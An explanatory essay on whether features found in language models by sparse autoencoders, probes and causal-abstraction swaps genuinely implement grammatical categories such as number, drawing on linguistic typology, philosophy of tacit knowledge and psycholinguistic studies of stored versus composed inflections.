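# Do language model features track linguists' categories or only resemble them?

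## Grammatical categories, model features and how features get their labels

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers stand for. They often describe what they find in grammatical terms, reporting that one unit responds to plural nouns, another to past-tense verbs and another to adjectives. A unit or direction that an analyst interprets as standing for something is called a feature, and the analyst's description of it is its label.

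A unit might be active on "dogs", "children" and "men" and inactive on "dog", "child" and "man". An analyst could label it "plural noun", but "word for several living creatures" and "noun that goes with 'are' rather than 'is'" also fit all six words. "Word ending in -s" does not, because "children" and "men" lack the -s. This ambiguity occurs in practice. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) searched the small open model Pythia-70M for plural features and found one unit that seemed to mark plural nouns for humans, such as "children", rather than plural nouns in general.

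Whether "plural noun" is the right label for a unit depends partly on what linguists mean by the term, which is less settled than it looks, and partly on how the analyst found and described the unit.

### How linguists identify a category

A grammatical category is a class or contrast that linguists posit to describe a language. Parts of speech such as noun, verb and adjective are categories. So are number, whose values in English are singular and plural, and tense, whose values include past and present. Linguists identify categories by form (the -s on "dogs"), meaning (more than one dog) and distribution, or what a word combines with ("these dogs are").

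Linguists sort words into classes mainly by distribution. In *Comparative Concepts*, Croft identifies English adjectives by four constructions: "tall" can stand before a noun ("a tall tree"), follow "be" ("that tree is tall"), take the ending -er ("taller") and follow "very". Many words pass only some of these tests. "Main" can stand before a noun ("the main road"), but English speakers don't say "mainer" or "the road is main". Whether "main" counts as an adjective therefore depends on which tests a linguist requires, and Croft has criticised other linguists for choosing tests opportunistically.

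For most nouns, form, meaning and distribution all indicate the same number. But "scissors are" is correct even when there is one pair on the table, and "news is" is correct despite the -s. Universal Dependencies' *Number*, the English guideline of a project that sets standards for grammatically annotated text, assigns number mainly by agreement, so "news" is singular and "scissors" gets a separate value for nouns that exist only in the plural. But it labels "minutes" plural in "10 minutes is not enough time", even though the verb is singular. Meaning is also unreliable, since English speakers use the plural in "zero degrees". Form and meaning can conflict in tense too. "Went" is a past-tense form, but in "it's time you went home" it refers to something that has not happened yet.

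Linguists also dispute whether a category such as "adjective" is the same in every language. Haspelmath (2010), in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, argues that it is not. He holds that each language has its own descriptive categories, which linguists define by patterns in that language alone. To compare languages, linguists create a second set of terms, comparative concepts, whose definitions apply to any language. Haspelmath's comparative "adjective" is a word that denotes a property and can narrow down what a noun refers to. The Spanish Future and the Future of Lezgian, a language of the Caucasus, both match the comparative concept "future tense", although the Spanish form also expresses probability and the Lezgian form also expresses habit. Haspelmath writes that comparative concepts can be more or less useful but cannot be right or wrong, and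 that they are not psychologically real.

Croft takes a similar view and adds that the English Adjective class is a historical individual, which arose with certain English constructions and will disappear with them. Generative linguists disagree. They treat noun and verb as kinds with inherent properties that are the same in any language, and they use observable patterns to identify them. Reiner, in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, also objects to the distinction itself, arguing that Haspelmath's comparative concepts are cross-linguistic categories after all.

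The dispute matters to anyone who labels a unit in a multilingual model "adjective". In Guaraní, a South American language, the word in "I am warm" takes verbal inflection. A unit that is active on both English "warm" and its Guaraní counterpart would match the comparative concept but not Guaraní's own word classes. A unit that is active on exactly the words that pass Croft's four tests would match the English class. The label "adjective" alone would not distinguish these two findings.

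### Tokens and activations

Language models read text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as words. Pythia-70M has 50,304 of them. Solinsky and Pakhomov explain that a frequent word is usually a single token, while a rarer word is split into pieces, and that the splits are not based on a linguistic analysis into stems and endings. "The man I saw yesterday" is five tokens.

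The model looks up a list of 512 numbers for each token, and six layers of computation then add to that list in turn. Components called attention heads copy information between positions, so the final list at "yesterday" may carry information about "man". An activation is any such list that the model computes at a token. In Pythia, as in most current models, information travels only from left to right. In "the sheep are", a linguist can tell from "are" that "sheep" is plural, but the activation at "sheep" cannot reflect "are" because it comes later.

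Some resemblance between activations and grammatical categories is to be expected, so a rough match is not very impressive. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces these models back to the distributional hypothesis of the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. Earlier systems that learned one fixed list of numbers per word already showed grammatical regularities. The numbers changed in much the same way from "walk" to "walked" as from "swim" to "swam". A system that learns from the contexts of words and a linguist who sorts words by their contexts are working from much the same evidence.

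### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons, each a single number in the activation, tend not to correspond to single features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is that the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

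A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few active units from a large dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of latent values $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

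$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\,z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ are what training adjusts, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training minimises the average of this loss over a great many activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

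The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the latent values multiplied by $\lambda$, which pushes most of them to zero.

In a toy example of the arithmetic, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder's corresponding rows are (1, −0.75), (−2, 1) and (0, 1.25), and all offsets are zero.

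| Token | Activation $x$ | Latents (A, B, C) | Reconstruction $\hat{x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| dogs | (3, 4) | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) |
| men | (1.5, 2) | (0, 0, 2.5) | (1.5, 2) |

For "dogs", the encoder computes 3 − 3 = 0 for A, −6 + 4 = −2 for B, which ReLU turns into 0, and 5 for C. Multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by 5 gives back (3, 4). A and B together, with values 3 and 4, would give the same result. But with $\lambda$ at 0.1, the penalty would be 0.7 for A and B and is only 0.5 for C alone, so training favours C. An analyst who saw this table might label C "plural".

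The loss doesn't refer to grammar or to the model's later output. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely. Other designs enforce sparsity differently. Solinsky and Pakhomov kept only the $k$ largest latent values at each token (a "TopK" SAE), and the SAEs in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treat a latent as off when its value is below a learned threshold.

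Sparseness fits grammatical categories somewhat poorly, because a latent for nouns would have to be active on a large share of all tokens. But in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) sorted the latents that are active unusually often and found a group tied to part of speech.

### Probes and interventions

An SAE produces unlabeled units, whereas a probe starts with a category. To probe for grammatical number, researchers gather tokens whose number they already know, record the model's activation $x$ at each, and train a simple classifier to predict the number. The classifier typically computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts "plural" when the result is above zero. Researchers then test it on words that were not in its training data. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about number in a form that a simple classifier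 can use, but the model itself may not use it. A probe for number also can't reveal that the model sorts nouns in some way no linguist has thought of.

An intervention changes an activation and measures the effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues intervened on latents because an SAE trained on activations might capture patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. To switch off latent $i$, they subtracted its contribution $z_i d_i$ from the activation $x$, where $d_i$ is the latent's direction, and ran the rest of the model. When they did this to a latent labelled "Arabic script", the model gave lower probability to the Arabic characters that followed. They also held latents at a high value while the model generated text, and the text matched the labels. For the unit that is active on "dogs", the natural intervention is to remove it and check whether the model still gives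 "are" a higher probability than "is".

### From examples to a label

Dictionaries contain thousands or millions of latents, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They first run a large body of text through the model under study, record where a latent is active and how strongly, and collect examples. Bricken and colleagues warn against keeping only the strongest examples, because many units that respond to unrelated things appear to respond to only one of them at high activations and show the mixture at lower ones. When their Arabic latent's activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, but at its weakest activations only a quarter were.

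The next step is to have a language model describe the latent. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 a set of 49 examples for each latent. Ten came from the strongest activations, 24 from the rest of the range and five from random text, and the last ten showed the latent's top-activating tokens in other contexts. The prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has ten texts that activate the latent and ten that do not. The inactive texts help rule out labels that are too broad. For example, activations on "dogs", "children" and "men" would support the label "noun" if there were no inactive "dog" to rule it out.

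The label is then tested on new text. In a fresh conversation, Claude received the label and sixty unseen passages of nine tokens each, and predicted the latent's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 9. The score was the rank correlation between those 540 predictions and the actual activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses simpler tests. In "detection" the judge identifies which passages activate the latent, and in "fuzzing" it decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it. A label that names the right tokens but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so a gap between the two scores can show that the label leaves out context.

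Of these steps, only scoring can really expose a wrong label, because the description was written to fit the collected examples, which are whatever the latent happened to respond to. Even then, the new text used for scoring must contain words for which the latent's activity doesn't match the label. The latent may be active where the label does not apply, which is a failure of specificity, or inactive where it does apply, which is a failure of sensitivity.

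Solinsky and Pakhomov's unit for human plurals shows why both matter. Under the label "plural noun", it would have perfect specificity, since every word that activates it is a plural noun. The error appears only on words like "tables" and "ideas", which the label wrongly predicts will activate the unit. Random passages contain many such words, so a scorer that uses these passages should detect the error. One of the filters in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a judge rate how consistently the activating examples fit the label. That judge would see an inactive "tables" only if the word happened to appear in the surrounding text. Distinguishing "plural noun" from "noun that goes with 'are'" is harder still, because the two labels differ on so few words that random text will rarely separate them. Someone has to choose the test words deliberately.

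Researchers can also check a latent without the judge. For Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues wrote a small program that recognises the characters and compared its output with the latent's activations. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text and 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The correlation was 0.74, and some of the tokens the latent missed were the Arabic prefix "al-", on which a different latent was active. For number, a corpus with Universal Dependencies annotation could replace that program, though the results would then depend on the annotators' decisions about words like "minutes".

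A poor score is hard to interpret because the problem may lie in the latent, the description or the judge. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes measures that skip the written description for similar reasons, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) analyzed 100 low-scoring cases and attributed 43.5% of them to bad automatic labels. A newer technique, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't label latents separately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how one copy of the model puts a whole activation into words and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from those words.

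A high score on new text doesn't show how a latent affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues therefore also asked Claude to predict, from the label alone, which next tokens each latent makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing, which is well above chance but not reliable. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that only some of the features marking plural nouns affected the verb when they altered them.

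## What it means for a feature to implement a category

The label "plural noun" can stand for at least four different claims about a model, so a feature can carry it whether or not it affects the verb. This table lists the claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it amounts to for grammatical number |
|---|---|
| A feature coincides with the category | In a particular sample of text, the feature is active on plural nouns and inactive on singular ones |
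| The model encodes the category | A simple probe can read number from the activations, even for nouns outside its training data |
| The model uses the category | Changing the number information in an activation changes the output to match, for example from "are" to "is" |
| The model implements the category | One internal state carries number wherever English grammar depends on it, including verbs, pronouns and words like "these" |

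A feature can match a linguistic category on a sample of words by coincidence. A weighted sum of the 512 numbers in a Pythia-70M activation, plus a constant, can split 513 words into any two groups, barring exact alignments among their activations. An analyst with 250 singular and 250 plural nouns can therefore find weights that separate them perfectly, and could do the same if a coin toss had sorted the nouns. Weights fitted this way may do no better than guessing on new nouns, in which case they give no reason to think that the model encodes grammatical number. An analyst can't adjust a single latent like this, but picking the best match from thousands of latents is also a way of fitting the sample.

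A model can encode a category without using it. Suppose a model has memorised which verb form follows each noun. "Dogs" and "tables" occur in similar contexts, so their activations may be similar enough for a probe to detect grammatical number, even in nouns the probe wasn't trained on. But this model chooses the verb form from the identity of the noun, so if a researcher erased the similarity and left the identity intact, the model would still write "are" after "dogs".

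A model can use a feature that doesn't implement a linguist's category. In a linguist's grammar, number is a single value that affects both verbs and pronouns, among other things. A model might instead have one state that determines verbs and another, learned separately, that determines pronouns. Changing the first would turn "the dogs are" into "the dogs is", but the model would still call the dogs "they". No single state in this model corresponds to number. A feature could also fall short by covering only some nouns, as a unit for human plurals would if it affected the verb after "children" but not after "tables".

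### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

The philosopher W. V. Quine drew a related distinction for human speakers in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). Behaviour fits a rule when the rule describes it correctly, and a rule guides behaviour when it is one of the causes of that behaviour. For Quine, a rule can guide a person's behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it.

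Quine imagines two grammars of English that allow exactly the same sentences. One is old-fashioned and based on Latin, and the other is a streamlined one by the linguist Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit all the boys, but each guides only the half who learned from it. Both also fit native speakers of English, but neither guides them.

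Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers follow one particular grammar without being able to state it. Quine did not rule this out, but asked what evidence could favour one of two grammars that allow the same sentences. For example, one grammar might divide the string ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is correct doesn't help, because the linguist has not yet worked out what the question means. Judgements about which sentences are well formed don't help either, since both grammars allow the same ones, so Quine suggested looking at which transformations or inferences speakers are disposed to accept.

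A language model that always writes "are" after plural subjects fits the English agreement rule, whatever happens inside it. A chatbot may also be able to recite the rule, even if the recited rule played no part in its choice of "are". The claim that a model implements grammatical number falls between these two, in a middle ground that Quine found obscure, so it needs its own criterion.

### One hundred entries or twenty-one axioms

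The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed such a criterion for speakers in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). Wright (1986) sets out and criticises Evans's example in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* The example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, in which each of the 100 sentences joins one predicate to one name. If "a" names John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" is true when John is bald.

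We can write down what a speaker of this language knows in two ways. One is a list of 100 entries, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. The other is a set of 21 axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for how a name and a predicate combine. Both give the same meaning for every sentence, so no test of what a speaker understands on a given day can distinguish them.

Evans treats the list and the axioms as different claims about what causes a speaker's understanding. A speaker has the list if 100 separate internal states each account for understanding one sentence. A speaker has the axioms if there are 20 states, one for each name and predicate, and two of them together account for the speaker's response to any sentence. Each state then helps account for the responses to ten sentences.

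The difference would show in how speakers learn and in what they lose after damage. Ten well-chosen sentences contain every name and every predicate once. A speaker with the axioms who understood those ten could understand the other 90 on first hearing, while a speaker with the list would have to learn each one separately. For the speaker with the axioms, damage to the state for "a" would remove all ten sentences that contain it, and damage to the states for both "a" and "F" would remove 19, since "Fa" contains both. A speaker with the list could lose any one sentence and keep the rest.

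If we replace names with stems and predicates with endings, the question becomes whether people store inflected forms or compose them. A thousand regular English verbs have 3,000 forms ending in -s, -ed and -ing. A speaker could store all 3,000, or store 1,000 stems, three endings and a rule for joining them. Both speakers would say "walked" and "jumping" correctly, but only the second could readily form the past tense of an invented verb. Psychologists have spent fifty years looking for differences of this kind in people. A speaker could also do both, storing "went" and composing "walked".

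Wright found two gaps in Evans's account. Evans counts 20 states for 21 axioms, so the axiom for combining names with predicates has no state of its own. Similarly, finding one feature for the stem "dog" and another for plural in a model doesn't show how the model combines them. Wright also pointed out that someone could accept all of Evans's evidence and keep the list, adding only that a single state is involved in every sentence containing "a". The evidence shows that these sentences share a cause, but not that the shared state means "John".

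The philosopher Martin Davies devised a case in which testing by damage gives the wrong result. As described in the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a speaker has the list, but its 100 entries are stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells kept alive by two kinds of nutrient. If the supply fails along a row, the speaker loses every sentence with a certain name, just as a speaker with the axioms would. Davies concluded that the test should be revision rather than loss. When the speaker learns that "a" names someone else, the test is whether that one change carries over to all ten sentences containing "a". *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* suggests that a cleverer version of the nutrient story might defeat this test too.

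The same problem affects interventions that only remove things. The model's processing of many plural nouns may depend on a direction in its activations that doesn't encode number, and removing that direction would then disrupt agreement for all of them. Replacing one value with another is a harder test to pass by accident. Cutting off a nutrient can destroy the speaker's understanding of "Fa", but no change in the nutrient's supply would make the speaker think "Fa" is about Harry.

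### Causal abstraction

Wright proposed starting from a program. To explain how pigeons find their way home, for example, a theorist would first write a program that could guide a bird home using what it can sense, and then investigate whether real pigeons embody that program. The program's axioms would not need to match the bird's internal states one to one. Wright admitted that nobody had yet said clearly what it means for a system to "embody" information.

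Researchers use causal abstraction to define mathematically what it means for a feature of a neural network to implement a category. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) relates a low-level model, the network with all its neurons, to a high-level model, a short algorithm with a few variables that people can understand. An alignment assigns each high-level variable a separate set of neurons and a function that translates their values into a value of the variable. Many different activations can translate into the same value, such as "plural".

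The values should distinguish only states that affect the output differently. Geiger and colleagues borrow the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, if swapping the state for "children" with the state for "tables" never changes the verb, then "plural" better describes the state that matters for agreement than "plural noun for humans" does.

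The test is an interchange intervention, or swap. The researcher runs the network on a base input but sets some of its neurons to the values they would have on a different input, called the source. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the high-level model and compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps after which the outputs agree:

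$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which both models give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tried}}$$

Exact causal abstraction requires agreement every time. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large models as aiming for an approximate version.

For example, English needs "is" after "Today the dog" and "were" after "Yesterday the cats". The high-level model of this agreement has one variable for the noun's number, one for tense, and a rule that maps each pair of values to a verb. The toy network has two neurons, $x_1$ and $x_2$, immediately before its verb output.

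| Prompt | Number | Tense | $(x_1, x_2)$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today the dog | singular | present | (−2, 0) | is |
| Today the cats | plural | present | (0, 2) | are |
| Yesterday the dog | singular | past | (0, −2) | was |
| Yesterday the cats | plural | past | (2, 0) | were |

For example, the base prompt could be "Yesterday the dog" and the source prompt "Today the cats". If number comes from the source and tense stays as it was in the base, the high-level model has a plural subject in the past and outputs "were". Neither prompt leads to "were" on its own, so the network can't pass the test by repeating its answer to the source.

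Copying $x_1$ from the source leaves the activation at (0, −2), and the network still writes "was". Copying $x_2$ instead gives (0, 2), which is the activation for "are". So neither neuron carries number by itself. But the analyst can define two new quantities from them:

$$n = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}, \qquad t = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2}$$

Now $n$ is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and $t$ is −1 for present and 1 for past. The base has $(n, t) = (-1, 1)$ and the source has $(1, -1)$. Copying only $n$ gives $(1, 1)$. Translating back with $x_1 = n + t$ and $x_2 = n - t$ gives $(2, 0)$, and the network writes "were". All other swaps between these prompts work too, so the IIA is 100%. The translation from neurons to $n$ and $t$ is called an alignment map. This one is linear because it consists of weighted sums. In real networks, researchers usually find the map by training it until the network's outputs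 after swaps match those of the high-level model.

A different network could produce the same four verbs with four neurons, one for each combination of number and tense. "Yesterday the dog" turns on the third neuron and "Today the cats" turns on the second. The fourth neuron, which produces "were", is off for both prompts, so swapping neuron states between them can't turn it on. Like Evans's list, this network stores one entry per combination, while the two-neuron network has separate states for number and tense. The swap distinguishes the two networks even though their outputs are identical.

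### The objection that any network matches any algorithm

The swap distinguishes the two networks only if the map is simple. An analyst could use a map that translates the activation (0, 0, 1, 0) of the four-neuron network into "singular, past" and (0, 1, 0, 0) into "plural, present". Swapping the second activation's number into the first gives "plural, past", which the map translates back into (0, 0, 0, 1), and the network writes "were". The network with the list now passes every swap as well, but the map, rather than the network, combines number with tense.

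Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. It supports the following argument.

1. A network implements an algorithm if some alignment map makes the two respond alike to every swap between inputs.
2. The map may be as complicated as the analyst likes, provided that it is reversible.
3. For any network that solves a task, and any algorithm that solves it too, such a map exists under four conditions: the possible inputs are countable, no layer of the network loses information about the input, every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, and the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
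4. Language models come close to meeting these conditions.
5. So a language model that solves a task implements practically every algorithm for that task, whether the algorithm uses rules or a stored list.

The third premise is the theorem. Each activation still contains all the information about the input, so an unrestricted map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select an activation that leads to the required output.

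The fourth premise is plausible but not certain. The set of possible texts is countable, and Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, almost surely lose no information when their weights are random and arithmetic is exact. The condition on outputs can fail in theory, but in practice models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary. If we accept the conclusion, "implements" no longer distinguishes between Evans's two speakers or between the two toy networks. Anyone who wants to keep the term therefore has to restrict which maps are allowed.

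The experiments make the problem look worse than the theorem does, because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia models sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their high-level algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the two names were repeated in the same or reverse order. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. With flexible non-linear maps, the IIA was 100% even for models with random weights. In a separate task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, the IIA for a small untrained network was above 80%.

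Differences found with simple maps can also disappear with more flexible ones. On the equality task, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer of the trained network than in earlier layers, which would normally suggest that the relevant variables had become harder to access there. Non-linear maps showed no such difference. A map that the theorem guarantees may still be hard to find. For one algorithm, which copies the first input and then computes the answer in one step, the IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm.

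### Simple maps and new cases

One reply is to allow only simple maps, in practice usually linear ones, which rules out the trick with the four-neuron network. A reversible linear map always turns a parallelogram into another parallelogram. In the two-neuron network, the states for "is", "are", "was" and "were" form a parallelogram, as they must if number and tense can vary independently. The four states stored in the four-neuron network don't form one, so no reversible linear map can separate them exactly into one coordinate for number and one for tense.

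The Pythia results also favour linear maps. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the largest non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. One would expect this if linear maps were detecting something the model had learned.

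Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but write that they can't justify it formally. Even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. There is also growing evidence that models encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. The best reason for the restriction is probably that the components of a transformer begin by taking weighted sums of the activation, so later components can readily pick up anything that a linear map isolates. But those components then apply non-linear operations, so this is a reason to start with linear maps, not a proof that nothing else counts. Researchers who used probes had the same disagreement about how complex a probe should be, and never settled it.

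The other reply is that a map must work on cases that played no part in finding it. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, the IIA was low. Yet the maps that did so well on untrained models had also passed a test on new sentences, which could contain names seen in training. New cases are therefore informative only if they differ from the training cases in the respect that matters. For number, an analyst would need nouns not used to find the map, and preferably new constructions as well.

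Each requirement partly makes up for what the other misses. A simple map has little room to contain the grammatical rule, and a map that works on new nouns can't be relying on a memorised list. A wrong map can still meet both requirements. One that detects a final -s will work on any number of new regular nouns, so the test has to include nouns such as "children" and "news", whose endings don't match their number. It also helps to run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model. If the swaps work just as well there, their success probably comes from the map rather than from anything the model learned.

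These restrictions make it possible to test the claim that a model implements grammatical number. An analyst first uses a simple map to find a state, working from some nouns and constructions. Swapping that state must then change verbs, pronouns and words like "these" as the high-level model predicts, with other nouns and in other constructions. The same procedure must also fail on an untrained copy of the model.

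### Categories as summaries

On another view, a category such as "plural" is a convenient summary of a vast number of facts about which words go together, not something a speaker or a model contains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares speakers to a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements are correctly described by complicated equations that the cyclist doesn't need to know. Unless there is a positive argument that speakers know the rules of grammar, the simplest view is that the rules only describe what speakers do.

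Quine supplies much of the best case for this view. Grammarians traditionally used tree diagrams of sentence structure as aids for specifying a set of sentences, and each grammarian built different trees for the same set. They also occasionally reject a sentence they have heard a native speaker say if this makes the grammar much simpler. There is no obvious reason why categories simplified in this way should have exact counterparts in a network that learned from untidy text. The categories also seem unnecessary as causes because, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, a network's weights and activations already account for everything it outputs. And if practically any algorithm can be aligned with the network, a successful alignment may show only that the analyst found a good summary. Someone who takes this view can still use "plural" to predict what a model will write, and loses nothing by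 refusing to look for that category inside the model.

The argument applies to people as much as to networks. Millière recalls that critics dismissed earlier neural networks as statistical approximations of linguistic behaviour that could never capture the competence behind it. On this view, the categories are real in people but only summaries of behaviour in networks. Supporting that claim would need evidence about what is inside both.

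The view of categories as summaries is a reasonable default, and neither a feature's match with a category on a sample nor a successful probe refutes it. But we can't predict from a summary of outputs what will happen when someone changes an internal state. The two toy networks have the same summary, but swapping number under a linear map produces "were" in only one of them. Quine himself allowed that further inquiry might show that one of two equivalent grammars is somehow implicit in speakers, once someone had made the criteria clear.

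If a single swap changed the verb, the pronoun and the determiner together, for nouns that the analyst had not tried before, the summary view would leave out something true about the model. Wright's question would remain, because an analyst could still describe the state as something that "dogs", "children" and "tables" share, without calling it "plural". The name is worth adding if it leads to predictions that this description doesn't. For example, someone who thinks that the state is the number that English verbs agree with has reason to expect it at "scissors" and not at "news", which doesn't follow from knowing only that the other three words share it.

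## Whether people store or compose inflected words

Like Evans's two speakers, people who store "walked" and people who compose it say the same thing, so psychologists rely on indirect evidence. They measure how quickly people recognise words, ask them for the past tense of invented verbs, test patients with brain damage, and study the mistakes people make when they have too much to remember.

Most of these experiments use the English past tense, because regular and irregular verbs form it differently but express the same meaning. Regular verbs take -ed, and speakers readily extend the ending to new verbs. In a well-known test, a child who sees a picture of a man "ricking" and is asked what he did yesterday usually answers "ricked", a word the child has never heard. English also has about 180 irregular verbs, such as "dig" and "teach", whose past tenses don't follow this pattern. Regular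 forms such as "walked" are therefore the most likely to be composed, and irregular forms such as "dug" are the most likely to be stored.

### Four accounts

Steven Pinker and Michael Ullman are the best-known defenders of the words-and-rules account, according to which people use two mental systems to inflect words. One is a memory for words, which holds irregular forms such as "dug", and the other is a rule that adds -ed to anything the speaker treats as a verb. Speakers who find "dug" in memory don't apply the rule. Memory links similar words, so people sometimes extend irregular patterns to new verbs, giving "splang" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling". On a strong version of the account, people never store regular forms, while on a weak version they store some but could do without them.

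David Rumelhart and James McClelland proposed an alternative in 1986. They trained a neural network to turn the sounds of a verb's stem into the sounds of its past tense, using a single set of connections for all verbs. Training on "help" and "helped" strengthens the connections between a final "p" and an added "t". Those connections also help the network turn "keep" into "kept", so it only has to learn the change of vowel. The network has no separate rule for -ed or entry for "walked". McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, defend this approach and treat rules as approximate descriptions of what people do.

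Other researchers hold that people take every inflected word apart. Marcus Taft proposed in the 1970s that readers strip the ending from a word like "likes" and then look up the stem. Linnaea Stockall and Alec Marantz extend the idea to irregular verbs. On this view, "felt" is "feel" plus the ending -t, "dug" is "dig" plus a silent ending, and a rule changes the vowel in each word.

Some linguists explain inflection without separate stems and endings. Joan Bybee proposes that people store whole words and link them wherever they share sound and meaning. "Started" is linked to "starting" through "start" and to "walked" through "-ed", and a stem is only a pattern in these links. Harald Baayen's discriminative lexicon has no list of stems or endings either. It learns to predict a word's meaning from small overlapping pieces of its form, and the form from the meaning.

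| Account | Effect of surface frequency | Past tenses of invented verbs | Regular and irregular verbs under damage or memory load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and rules | Present for irregular forms, and for regular forms only if people have stored them | Any verb can take -ed, whatever it sounds like; irregular patterns extend to similar verbs | Damage can impair either kind separately; regular forms take up more working memory |
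| Single network | Present for irregular forms; weak or absent for regular ones, which share connections with many other verbs | Similarity to known verbs matters for both kinds | Differences depend on sound, meaning and frequency, not on regularity itself |
| Decomposition of every form | Possible for both kinds, if people learn how often a stem and an ending go together | Depends on how many rules there are and how specific they are | No general difference, because people compose both kinds |
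| No stems or endings | In Bybee's version, strong for common forms and weak for rare ones, which depend on their links | Similarity to known words matters for both kinds | No general difference, because neither kind has its own system |

### Surface frequency

People recognise common words faster than rare ones. Psychologists often measure this with a lexical decision task, in which a person sees a string of letters and decides as quickly as possible whether it is a word. If people store "jumps" as a whole, their speed should depend on its surface frequency, which is how often "jumps" itself occurs. If they recognise it only by way of "jump", their speed should depend on its base frequency, which is the combined frequency of "jump", "jumps", "jumped" and "jumping".

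Alegre and Gordon (1999), in *Frequency Effects and the Representational Status of Regular Inflections*, separated the two by choosing words with similar base frequencies and very different surface frequencies. "Jumps" and "shoes", for example, both have a base frequency of 58 per million words of text, but "jumps" occurs once per million words and "shoes" 44 times. For comparison, they also tested adjectives such as "nimble" and "docile", which have no parts to take apart, so people must store them whole. Their five experiments gave these results:

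| Experiment | Words | Base frequency per million | Surface frequency per million | Change in response time for a tenfold rise in surface frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 regular forms | 99 to 122 | 0 to 101 | 8 ms faster |
| 2 | 68 regular forms | 49 to 60 | 0 to 44 | 32 ms faster |
| 3 | 50 regular forms | 49 to 60 | 0 to 6 | no reliable change |
| 3 | 50 adjectives | – | 0 to 6 | 57 ms faster |
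| 4 | 94 regular forms | 25 to 31 | 0 to 24 | 23 ms faster |
| 5 | 94 adjectives | – | 0 to 24 | 92 ms faster |

The effects of 8 and 23 milliseconds were reliable across participants but not across words, so a different set of words might not show them. The effect in the second experiment was reliable across both. When Alegre and Gordon split that experiment's words at the median frequency, 6 per million, they found an effect of 44 milliseconds above it and none below. They concluded that people store regular forms whole if they occur more than about 6 times per million words, and recognise rarer ones through their parts.

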